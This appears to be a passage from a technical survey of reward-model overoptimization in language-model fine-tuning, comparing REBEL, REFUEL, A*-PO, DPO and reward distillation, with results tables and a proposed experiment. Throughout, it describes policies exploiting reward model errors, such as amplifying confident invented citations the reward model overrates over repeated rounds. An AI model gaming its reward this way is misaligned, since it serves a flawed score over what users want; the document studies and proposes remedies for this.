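The policy moved less at a penalty of 0.5 than at 1, although a weaker penalty should let it move further. Something other than the exact solution therefore determined the outcome, most likely the optimizer. The win rate rises with KL divergence in all four rows, so these runs show no overoptimization up to a divergence of 29.

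### Three rounds on Llama 3

Gao, Chang and colleagues tested larger rounds on Llama 3 8B Instruct. In each round, the policy generated five responses to each of the roughly 64,000 prompts in UltraFeedback. ArmoRM, a public reward model, scored them, and the regression used the best and worst of the five. Choosing this pair widens the score gap and makes high-scoring responses more common in the data, which lowers the coverage term for good comparison policies. The DPO baseline trained on the same pairs as REBEL's first round.

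| Policy | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | Arena Hard | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.9 | 22.3 | 8.10 | 51.7 |
| DPO | 44.9 | 34.0 | 8.11 | 51.8 |
| REBEL, round 1 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 8.13 | 51.8 |
| REBEL, round 2 | 50.0 | 30.4 | 8.07 | 50.3 |
| REBEL, round 3 | 49.7 | 30.0 | 8.01 | 49.8 |

The first round produced most of the gain. In later rounds, Arena Hard fell from 34.5 to 30.4 and then 30.0, and MT-Bench and TruthfulQA also declined, while AlpacaEval rose slightly and then leveled off. Gao, Chang and colleagues conjecture that the policy overfitted the training data, and suggest that a larger and more diverse dataset might help.

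The overfitting conjecture is plausible, since every round used the same prompts. But the policy might instead have been exploiting ArmoRM's errors, and these results can't distinguish the two. If the policy overfit, ArmoRM's scores would rise on the training prompts but not on new ones. If it exploited ArmoRM's errors, the scores would rise on new prompts too, while independent judges liked the responses less. Gao, Chang and colleagues don't report ArmoRM's scores for each round.

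$\beta$ also changed over the three rounds, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$, and $\gamma$ was zero, so no penalty tied the policy to its starting point. At $\beta=10^{-6}$, a score gap of 1 gives a target of a million nats, so the loss only weights each pair by its score gap, as in the *Llama-Nemotron* runs. REBEL's small lead over DPO in the first round is therefore evidence for weighting pairs by their gaps, not for giving them finite targets.

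### Why repetition may expose the reward model's errors

The claim that repeated rounds find errors that a fixed dataset would miss is an argument. None of REBEL's experiments isolates the effect.

Suppose one in every 10,000 responses contains a flaw, such as a confident but invented citation, and the reward model scores these responses 2 points above ordinary ones. A fixed dataset of 10,000 responses contains one example on average, and more than a third of such datasets contain none. At $\beta=1$, an exact regression raises the frequency of the flaw to about 7 in 10,000, but no further.

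With repeated rounds, the next batch comes from the changed policy. Each exact round multiplies the odds of the flaw by $e^2$, or 7.4:

| Round | Flawed responses in 10,000 new samples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 54 |
| 4 | 388 |
| 5 | 2,296 |

Resetting the reference each round renews the target, so the policy never reaches a margin at which the push stops. Each batch also contains more of the flaw, which gives the network more examples to learn it from. A score error that was harmless in the first round because the policy almost never triggered it can therefore dominate the fifth. In their image experiments, Gao, Chang and colleagues trained a generator for 100 epochs against a predictor of aesthetic quality that tends to give artwork the highest scores. The generator started with plain pictures of animals and ended with artistic drawings. Training with PPO had the same effect.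 Whether that counts as an error depends on what the user wanted, but it shows that repeated optimization can pull a policy toward the kind of output its reward model scores highly.

Offline training can also exploit reward model errors, because a network can learn a flaw it has never seen if the flaw resembles something that scored well. One offline round with a small enough $\beta$ can also reach the same exact solution as repeated rounds. But repetition corrects one kind of error that offline training doesn't. When the policy drifts toward responses that no one has scored, the next round scores them and makes the bad ones less likely. The 2.8-billion-parameter summarization results fit this, because all three methods that drew new samples had less than half of DPO's KL divergence. So repetition probably reduces the harm from poor coverage and increases the harm from reward model errors,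 and which effect is larger depends on how good the reward model is.

Repetition also makes errors easier to find. If people labelled 1,000 new pairs in the first round of the example, they would probably see no flawed responses, but in the fourth round they would see about 78. A developer could retrain the reward model on those labels between rounds, which REBEL doesn't do.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this remedy with PPO in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a small Pythia policy for four rounds. In each round, they used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label responses from the latest policy, then trained a proxy with 70 or 160 million parameters on the labels. The proxies became more robust from round to round, and training them on the labels from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. But gains diminished after three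 rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after four in every setting.

Wolf and colleagues also compared starting points for each round. Restarting from the original policy was robust but limited how far optimization could go, while policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimization. REBEL may have the same problem because its rounds always continue from the latest policy, although these experiments used PPO, not the regression.

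### Resetting the reference and losing the best response

There is also an argument for resetting the reference. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that REINFORCE can make the best response extremely rare even while the average score rises, which the paper calls coverage collapse.

REINFORCE can raise the average score while making the best response less likely. For example, three responses have scores of 1, 0.95 and 0, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. REINFORCE changes each response's parameter by its probability times the difference between its score and the average, so the second response's parameter increases more than the first's because the second response is more common. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the average score rises from 0.865 to 0.876, but the best response's probability falls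 from 0.200 to 0.198. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which this continues, even with exact gradients, until the best response is exponentially rare and training nearly stalls. A KL penalty toward the original policy doesn't prevent this, because the penalty has to be weak for the policy to improve much.

Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty in every round without limiting how far the policy can move in total. In the small case, an exact mirror descent step at $\beta=1$ raises the best response's probability from 0.20 to 0.22. An exact step never lowers the probability of the highest-scoring response, because no other response's probability is multiplied by a larger factor. Huang and colleagues prove that several algorithms with resets, including REBEL with both responses sampled from the current policy, reach nearly optimal scores. The resources they need depend on how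 often the original model gives the best responses. The proof is for policies that adjust only a final linear layer on top of fixed features. It also covers the squared-loss methods behind the Kimi models of 2025, which subtract an estimated baseline, such as the average score for a prompt, instead of pairing responses.

Huang and colleagues take the reward as given, so "best" means highest-scoring. If the reward model scores a flawed response highest, the same guarantee keeps the flaw from disappearing. In the example with response A, its probability rises in every round.

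### Conversations with several turns

REBEL treats a prompt and a response as a complete episode. A developer can apply it to a conversation by training on the last turn, with the earlier turns as part of the prompt. But another model usually wrote those earlier turns, and the trained policy would have written different ones. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a version of REBEL called REFUEL.

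In each round, the policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. It then writes two different responses at that turn and continues both conversations to the end. The reward model scores the two conversations, and the regression matches the policy's margin between the two responses to the difference in final scores. This difference is a noisy but unbiased estimate of how much better one response is than the other, including its effect on the rest of the conversation. The regret bound now requires coverage of both the conversations a good policy would get into and the responses it would give there.

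Gao, Zhan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with ArmoRM as the reward model and Llama 3.1 70B simulating the user. GPT-4 compared the trained model's outputs with the starting policy's on 500 five-turn conversations.

| Policy | Average win rate (%) | Win rate at turn 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL on the last turn, everything from the dataset | 46.7 | 42.2 |
| REBEL on the last turn, earlier turns from the dataset | 51.5 | 48.4 |
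| REBEL on the last turn, whole conversation new | 54.2 | 57.8 |
| REBEL on every turn, earlier turns from the dataset | 54.2 | 54.6 |
| REFUEL, round 1 | 56.3 | 59.4 |
| REFUEL, round 2 | 56.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, no further training | 61.2 | 55.4 |

Training with REBEL on the dataset's responses left the policy worse than it started, and each step toward fresh samples improved it. A model trained with REFUEL beat one almost nine times its size at the fourth and fifth turns, though not on average. The second round added 0.3 points, far too small a gain to detect with 500 conversations.

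In another test, the user's questions came from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning conversations. A REBEL policy had the highest reward model score (0.93), won 70.4 percent of comparisons, and had a KL divergence of 121.7. REFUEL scored 0.87, won 79.6 percent, and had a divergence of 93.2. As in the summarization experiments, the reward model's ranking of the policies differed from the judge's.

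### Regression for reasoning

Developers have since applied the same regression to math problems, where a program can check the final answer and no learned reward model is necessary. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, avoid pairing responses by estimating the constant that pairing cancels. That constant is $\beta\log Z(x)$, and $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's responses. Their method, A*-PO, samples eight responses per problem from the reference policy and computes

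$$\hat V(x)=\beta\log\Big(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}e^{\,r(x,y_i)/\beta}\Big).$$

A*-PO then regresses $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ onto $r(x,y)-\hat V(x)$ on fresh samples from the current policy, using one response per problem. Like REBEL, it trains on fresh samples, but it keeps the reference policy fixed instead of resetting it.

For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on competition math, the comparison was:

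| Method | Training time (hours) | Peak memory (%) | KL divergence | Accuracy on MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | – | 62.8 |
| PPO | 20.5 | 92.8 | 0.133 | 74.4 |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 77.8 | 0.172 | 73.2 |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 98.8 | 0.124 | 74.6 |
| A*-PO | 11.0 | 76.6 | 0.078 | 76.2 |

A*-PO clearly saves time and memory. REBEL processes two responses at once, and it ran out of memory when Brantley and colleagues tried responses of up to 16,384 tokens. Accuracy differed by no more than about 3 points on 500 problems, and REBEL was slightly ahead with the 3-billion-parameter model.

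They estimated $\hat V$ with $\beta=0.5$ but ran the regression with $\beta=0.001$, so $\hat V$ is the wrong constant for the regression. If the reference policy solves a problem half the time, $\hat V$ is about 0.72 and the target log ratio for a correct answer is about 280 nats. A policy that always answered correctly would need an average log ratio of only 0.69 nats. As in REBEL's first Llama 3 round, the policy never gets close to its targets.

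*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) brings back a moving reference. Its method, OAPL, is for training systems in which the copy of the model that writes the responses lags behind the copy in training. It penalizes KL divergence from the lagging copy and includes no penalty toward the original model. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) relates A*-PO and OAPL to a simpler objective. With $\ell$ for the log ratio between the trained policy and the one that wrote the response, and $\hat A$ for the score minus the estimated constant,

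$$\hat A\,\ell-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\ell^2=-\frac{1}{2\beta}\big(\beta\ell-\hat A\big)^2+\text{a term that doesn't depend on the policy}.$$

Minimizing the squared error is therefore the same as raising the log-probability of each response in proportion to $\hat A$, with a quadratic penalty for changing it. When the score comes from checking the answer, it is wrong far less often than a learned reward model's score, so these methods can repeat the regression at much lower risk. But a response that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning still gets the full score, and the regression makes that response more likely.

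## Testing whether distillation reduces overoptimization

Reward distillation prevents overoptimization if the gold reward no longer falls as the policy moves away from the reference policy. If the gold reward still falls, distillation has only changed the cause from DPO's unlimited margins to the reward model's errors. The distillation loss can reach zero in either case. A single benchmark score isn't enough to tell them apart, because a method whose gold reward peaks high and then drops steeply can score well or badly depending on when training stopped.

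### A test that separates a cure from a transfer

The test needs a gold judge that plays no part in training and is separate from the reward model that the policy distills. The judge should be trained on different labels and preferably start from a different language model, since two models with the same origins probably share many errors. A broad benchmark is a weak substitute. In a pilot by Sun and colleagues, the judge's average score rose clearly during training, while MT-Bench scores fluctuated too much to show a trend.

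A developer then trains policies from the same reference policy in five ways:

- DPO on the preference labels, without a reward model
- DPO on the same pairs, with the reward model's scores choosing the winners
- offline distillation of the reward model's margins on the same pairs
- online training against the same reward model
- offline distillation of the gold judge's margins on the same pairs

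The reward model learns only from the preference labels, so it has no information that label-only DPO lacks. DPO on the reward model's choices differs from distillation only in that it ignores the size of the score margins. Distilling the gold judge's scores removes the score errors, so any remaining decline must come from poor coverage or from the optimization.

Each method needs runs at several values of $\beta$ and several checkpoints per run. For every checkpoint, the developer samples new responses to held-out prompts and records the average proxy score, the average gold score and the KL divergence from the reference policy. Plotting both scores against KL divergence makes the methods comparable, since the same $\beta$ allows very different amounts of divergence under different losses. The developer should also score the DPO policies' responses with the reward model, to show whether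 distillation raised the proxy score by more than it raised the gold score.

The runs have to go far enough to show a decline. Aouad and colleagues place the turning point near $\log M$, which is about 11.5 nats for 100,000 comparisons, but their theory gives only the rough scale. REBEL's summarization policies were still improving at 29 nats. The evaluation also needs enough prompts, because detecting a 3-point difference in win rate between two checkpoints takes about 2,100 independent comparisons per checkpoint.

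### Forecasting the result before training

A developer can estimate the start of both curves from the reference policy alone. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the largest reward gain under a KL penalty equals $\beta$ times the sum of the two KL divergences between the optimal policy and the reference policy, one in each direction. In the first three-response example with correct scores, both divergences are about 0.33, and the reward rises by 0.65. The paper also writes the gain as a covariance under the reference policy. The same algebra works for a gold reward $V$ that training never uses:

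$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[V]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(V,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

The developer samples responses from the reference policy, scores each one with the reward model and the gold judge, and computes the right-hand side for every $\beta$ of interest. In the earlier example, the reference policy produces the overrated response A once in 100 samples, so about 100 of 10,000 samples would be A. That is enough for the forecast to show, before anyone trains a policy, the true reward rising and then falling.

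The forecast describes the exact solution, so it also helps interpret a trained policy. If the policy's gold reward falls as forecast, the reward model's scores caused the drop. If it falls well below the forecast, the cause is coverage or optimization.

Estimating a policy at a KL divergence of $K$ nats takes roughly $e^K$ samples, so with 10,000 samples the method covers only about 9 nats. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar limit. *Theoretical Limits* found that it closely matches the best attainable trade-off between reward and KL divergence, but with $n=1{,}000$ it moves the policy by only about 6 nats.

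The paper claims to disprove that reward grows with the square root of KL divergence. This is too strong a claim, since normally distributed scores with standard deviation $s$ give a gain of exactly $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. But other distributions give different curves, so a developer should measure where the peak is rather than predict it from a fitted formula.

### What each outcome would show

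The table assumes that label-only DPO's gold reward falls at some point in the range tested, since otherwise there is nothing to cure.

| Gold reward of the policy distilled offline | Proxy score on its new samples | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising or levels off where DPO's falls | Rises | A cure, up to the largest KL divergence tested |
| Falls, but not when the policy distills the gold judge | Rises | A transfer, since the reward model's errors cause the decline |
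| Falls, even when the policy distills the gold judge | Falls or stays flat | Poor coverage, with the policy drifting to responses no one scored |
| Peaks higher than DPO's and then falls | Rises | Better use of the labels up to the peak, and a transfer beyond it |
| Follows DPO's curve but stops at a smaller KL divergence | Rises less | No more than early stopping would achieve |

Comparing online training with offline distillation of the same reward model helps locate the reward model's errors. If the online policy's performance declines while the distilled policy's holds steady at the same KL divergence, the online policy is producing responses that the reward model scores too highly and that the fixed dataset lacks. If both decline, the reward model scores ordinary responses inaccurately too.

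Repeating the test with better reward models would strengthen a conclusion that overoptimization transfers, because better reward models should make the decline smaller or later. Reward model size and the number of labels are the obvious things to vary. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the evidence for a weak effect of policy size comes from only two sizes, so a result from one small policy may not hold for a larger one.

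### Training on summaries with a length skew

Fisch and colleagues ran part of this test on Reddit summaries. They trained a reward model on human comparisons to serve as the gold judge, or oracle, and used it to relabel every pair in the dataset. Longer summaries, defined as having at least 10 percent more tokens, won 61 percent of the relabelled pairs. They then selected sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won a chosen share of the time, from 0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1. At 0.2, the shorter summary usually wins, which is the opposite of the oracle's tendency.

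For each share, they trained policies with DPO, with IPO, and by distillation from a single reward model trained on the same 30,000 pairs. For the pessimistic ensemble, they drew five subsets of each training set, with shares of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and trained a reward model on each. In each batch, the policy was trained by regression to match the margins of whichever reward model it already matched best, and a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ discouraged it from moving further than necessary from the reference policy.

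Success was measured by comparing the oracle's average score for the trained policy's summaries with its average score for the starting policy's. Distillation from one reward model beat both DPO and IPO at every share of 0.5 or less and above 0.6, and it was the best method above 0.6. The ensemble was generally the best method at 0.5 or less. These advantages over DPO and IPO were statistically significant at the 1 percent level, and every method improved on the starting policy.

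This is good evidence that distillation can produce a better policy, but it doesn't show whether distillation reduces overoptimization or only transfers it. Fisch and colleagues compare each method at its best $\beta$ for each share, with one checkpoint per method. They don't plot the oracle's score against KL divergence or report how highly the distilled reward model scored the policy's summaries. The policies might have been well short of the point where the reward model's errors begin to dominate.

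The oracle judge also wasn't fully independent, because it started from the same small model as the distilled reward models and the policies. A distilled reward model could in principle have reproduced the oracle exactly. A human judge's preferences might be harder to learn.

### Why a reward model trained on the same pairs could help

The reward model was trained on the same skewed pairs as DPO, so it's not obvious why distilling its scores would help. Suppose both networks could compare summaries only by length. If the longer summary is preferred in 20% of the training pairs, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry margin for it is $\log(0.2/0.8)=-1.39$ for both the reward model and the DPO policy. On the full relabelled dataset, the margin would be $\log(0.61/0.39)=0.45$. Distillation would copy the wrong margin and give no advantage, so the gain must come from something the reward model learned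 besides length.

The reward model could learn a lot from the skewed datasets because they contain no false labels. Fisch and colleagues changed which pairs entered the training set but kept each pair's original label. A reward model that learned to score content as the oracle does would not be misled by length, however skewed the dataset. The experiment therefore tests whether a method can resist a misleading pattern in correct labels. A developer whose annotators wrongly favor short summaries has a harder problem, because the reward model would be trained to reproduce their mistake.

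Lin and colleagues found that explicit reward models generalize better to unfamiliar data, which may explain the gain here, since a trained policy's own summaries are also unfamiliar. The reward models' accuracy advantage was 3 points, which may or may not be enough to account for the gain.

The finite targets probably helped as well. A policy can easily widen many margins at once by raising the probability of stopping, which shortens all its summaries. DPO keeps rewarding wider margins, while distillation stops once they reach the target. Plotting summary length against KL divergence would test this, but Fisch and colleagues don't report the lengths.

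A finite target alone doesn't seem to be enough. Fisch and colleagues also trained policies with DPO plus the $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ penalty, which gives DPO a finite optimum. It did no better than the distillation methods, and they conclude that the distillation loss itself matters. The main thing penalized DPO lacks is graded margins, since in their simplified analysis of a single pair its target margin is the same for every pair, much like IPO's.

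*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) suggests another reason for DPO's problems. In its constructed example, DPO has unlimited preference data and exact optimization, but the model is too limited to fit every comparison. DPO's solution then depends on how often each pair appears and can favor the wrong responses. Fisch and colleagues' procedure changes how often each pair appears.

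However, distillation has the same weakness. If a network must give two kinds of pairs the same margin, and their targets are 0 and 2, the best squared-error fit is 0.4 when the first kind makes up 80 percent of the data and 1.6 when it makes up 20 percent. The explicit reward model also depends on the frequencies when it can't fit all the pairs. Misspecification can therefore explain why skewed data hurts, but not by itself why it hurts distillation less.

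The ensemble's success is easier to explain. When the training data favored short summaries, the policy mostly matched reward models trained on subsets favoring long ones, and vice versa. These models were more useful for guiding the policy despite their small training sets. When the longer summary wins in only 20% of the 30,000 pairs, or 6,000 pairs, a subset in which it wins 80% of the time can hold at most 7,500 pairs.

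Building such subsets requires knowing that length is the problem. Fisch and colleagues also tried an ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model and found no gain. Reward models trained on the same pairs in the same way probably make the same mistakes, so adding more of them corrects little.

### Dialogue data without the skew

The advantage mostly disappeared on data that Fisch and colleagues had not skewed. They trained on Anthropic's helpfulness dataset and used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the responses. In direct comparisons, distillation from one reward model and DPO each won 48.2 percent, and the rest were ties. The ensemble won 49.7 percent to DPO's 46.9. Against the starting policy, the ensemble won 65.8 percent, single-model distillation 65.6 percent and DPO 64.2 percent.

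Fisch and colleagues describe these as modest gains. A difference of 2.8 points between wins and losses would need nearly 5,000 comparisons to stand out from chance, and a tie at 48.2 percent is no evidence of a gain. The helpfulness dataset has human labels, with mistakes and near-ties that graded targets should handle better than DPO. Yet the graded loss showed no clear advantage here, even though many labels were probably wrong. Sun and colleagues had also found no advantage when every label was correct. The result doesn't show a transfer either, since the distilled policy was no worse than DPO's.

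### Online training against a learned reward model

Sun and colleagues saw overoptimization directly when they stopped treating the reward as exact. They hid the judge's scores and trained new reward models on the 120,000 labelled pairs, starting from the same 8- and 70-billion-parameter models as the policies. They then trained policies online against these reward models and evaluated the policies with the hidden judge.

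At 8 billion parameters, the KL form reached an average score of 5.355, compared with 5.660 when the policy trained on the judge's exact scores and 5.503 for label-only DPO. The starting policy scored 5.284. The table gives the gains over the starting policies on held-out real conversations:

| Training | 8B gain | 70B gain |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the labels, offline | 0.219 | 0.336 |
| KL form, online, exact judge | 0.376 | 0.447 |
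| KL form, online, learned reward model | 0.071 | 0.034 |
| Squared form, online, exact judge | 0.333 | 0.327 |
| Squared form, online, learned reward model | 0.051 | 0.015 |

The learned reward model preserved about a fifth of the KL form's gain at 8 billion parameters and less than a tenth at 70 billion. During training, the learned reward model's score kept rising while the judge's score fell. This pattern of a transfer appeared with both losses, so the KL form's bounded gradients didn't prevent it.

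The figures may even be too favorable. If Sun and colleagues chose checkpoints by the judge's score in these runs too, the table shows each policy near its best, before most of the decline. A developer without an exact judge might have trained for longer and ended up with a worse policy.

Label-only DPO and the learned reward model used the same labels, so missing information can't explain the gap between them. The gap more likely arose because the reward model had to score responses unlike those it was trained on. Each training pair compared the best of several responses from the starting policy with a random one. An online policy soon produces mostly good responses, and these pairs provided little training in telling good responses apart.

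The 70-billion-parameter runs provide little evidence about the effect of reward model size, although they seem to contradict the finding of Gao, Schulman and Hilton that larger reward models give higher gold rewards. Sun and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss and the larger one with a regression loss, and they ran each 70-billion-parameter policy only once.

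All the runs in the table that used a learned reward model were online. Online training differs from label-only DPO both in depending on the reward model and in sampling its own responses, so the results can't show which difference was harmful. If an offline policy distilled from the same learned model scored about 5.50, that would point to the online search as the cause. A score of about 5.35 would mean that the reward model's margins are harmful even on the responses it was trained on.

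Sun and colleagues argue that a few rounds of offline training are much less likely to lead to reward hacking than fully online training. They recommend repeated offline RPO with new labels when developers can afford human annotators. But their own repeated rounds used the exact judge, so they didn't test this advice with a fallible one.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) similarly reports that online training with PPO did worse than label-only DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model because PPO severely overoptimized its reward model. The paper attributes DPO's advantage to having no reward model to exploit, but notes that DPO has a different form of overoptimization, in which the policy overfits its training data and favors unfamiliar responses.

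### Newer tests of offline distillation

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) nearly supplies the comparison missing from Sun and colleagues' table. It trains a reward model on preference pairs and uses it to estimate how often people would prefer each response. The policy then learns to reproduce those probabilities offline. This resembles the KL form of RPO, but the paper assumes that people's preferences depend directly on the probabilities of an ideal language model, so the ratio that the policy has to match doesn't include the reference policy. It reports that its methods generally win more comparisons than the baselines on Reddit summaries and produce more preferred responses in general chat.

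*Beyond RLHF* also gives a theoretical guarantee that the KL divergence of the learned policy from the ideal one shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs. The guarantee assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy class contains the ideal policy. It covers random mistakes in the labels, which average out as the data grows, but not systematic ones, such as annotators favoring confident answers, because more labels would only teach the reward model the same mistake more precisely.

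*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares offline and online distillation. In its experiments, online versions of DPO and reward distillation beat the offline ones and improved steadily from round to round, whereas existing methods sometimes got worse. By contrast, several of REBEL's benchmark scores fell in later rounds on Llama 3.

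Their explanation is that each round improves coverage. In the worst case, an offline learner that sees only responses from the reference policy needs a number of pairs proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$ to reduce its error to $\varepsilon$, where $C$ measures how poorly the reference policy covers the best responses. Online DPO needs a number proportional to $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes $10{,}000\,C$ pairs offline and about $4.6\,C$ online. They prove even faster rates for reward distillation when the rewards are noiseless, since a score margin carries more information than a random preference label.

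These results assume that the annotator's preferences are exactly right on average, so moving closer to them is always an improvement, and overoptimization, in the sense of a falling gold reward, can't occur. The results support using fresh samples to fix poor coverage, but the rates don't guarantee improvement when the reward model consistently scores the wrong response higher.

Lee and colleagues also used separate judges to test offline distillation from a learned reward model in their image experiments. They didn't plot the results against KL divergence, so the experiments don't show whether the small loss of prompt accuracy from training on an aesthetic score would have grown with further training.

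### Signs of transfer and their remedies

A developer who can't run the full test can still look for signs that the policy is copying reward model errors, and for signs of similar-looking problems.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy score rises on new samples while the gold score falls | The policy favors responses that the reward model overrates | Return to the checkpoint with the best gold score, label samples from later checkpoints and retrain the reward model |
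| The forecast from reference samples already shows the gold reward falling | The reward model misjudges ordinary responses | Improve or replace the reward model before training a policy |
| Both scores fall on new samples while the training loss stays low | The policy has drifted to responses no one scored | Score fresh samples and add a penalty that keeps the policy near the reference |
| Response length or another simple trait changes steadily with KL divergence | The reward model may use the trait as a shortcut | Train reward models on subsets with different shares of the trait |
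| Several reward models agree on the reference policy's responses but not on the trained policy's | The policy has moved beyond the reward models' training data | Combine their scores cautiously and raise $\beta$ |
| The gold score rises with one judge and falls with another | One judge may share the reward model's errors | Collect human comparisons and choose a judge from another model family |
| Later rounds of training do worse than earlier ones | Repeated optimization has magnified small errors, or the policy has overfitted its prompts | Use fewer rounds, with new prompts and labels between them |

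Retraining the reward model is the most direct remedy for the first sign, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the gains shrink with each retraining, as they did in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

Combining several reward models requires no new labels, and *Theoretical Limits* proves that averaging an ensemble's scores reduces the harm from reward errors. In the first three-response example, if one of five reward models gives the worst response, A, a score of 3 and the others correctly give it 0, the average is 0.6. At $\beta=1$, the policy trained on the averages reaches a true reward of 1.18, compared with 0.31 for the policy trained on the faulty model's scores alone and 1.35 for one trained on correct scores. Averaging does not help if all five models make the same mistake.

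Taking the lowest score for each response is more cautious than averaging. In this case it would restore A's correct score of 0. But if one model wrongly gave the best response, C, a score of 0 instead of 2, taking the lowest score would yield a true reward of only 0.80, compared with 1.21 for averaging. Taking the lowest score therefore protects better than averaging against overrated responses but worse against underrated ones. Overrated responses are the larger danger because training pushes the policy toward them.

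Fisch and colleagues aim to maximize the worst-case improvement across their ensemble, but their method doesn't quite do this. Their Theorem 2 states that the best worst-case policy is the one closest to the reference policy among those implied by the individual reward models. The proof swaps the order of a maximum and a minimum, which is valid only if the set of reward models also includes their weighted averages.

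Suppose two reward models score two equally likely responses in opposite ways, one giving 1 and $-1$ and the other $-1$ and 1. The safest policy is the reference policy, whose worst-case improvement is zero. The theorem would instead select a policy that follows one of the models and gives the response it scores higher a probability of 0.88. At $\beta=1$, that policy's worst-case objective is $-1.09$. Including averages of the reward models would fix this, because the average of these two scores both responses equally and leaves the policy unchanged. In practice, the method picks the reward model that requires the least change to the policy. This is a sensible form of caution, but that model can still be wrong.

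*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case idea to DPO's implicit rewards, so it needs no separate reward model. Its method could be another baseline in the test. If it matched distillation from an ensemble at the same KL divergence, the benefit would be due more to the worst-case approach than to the explicit scores.
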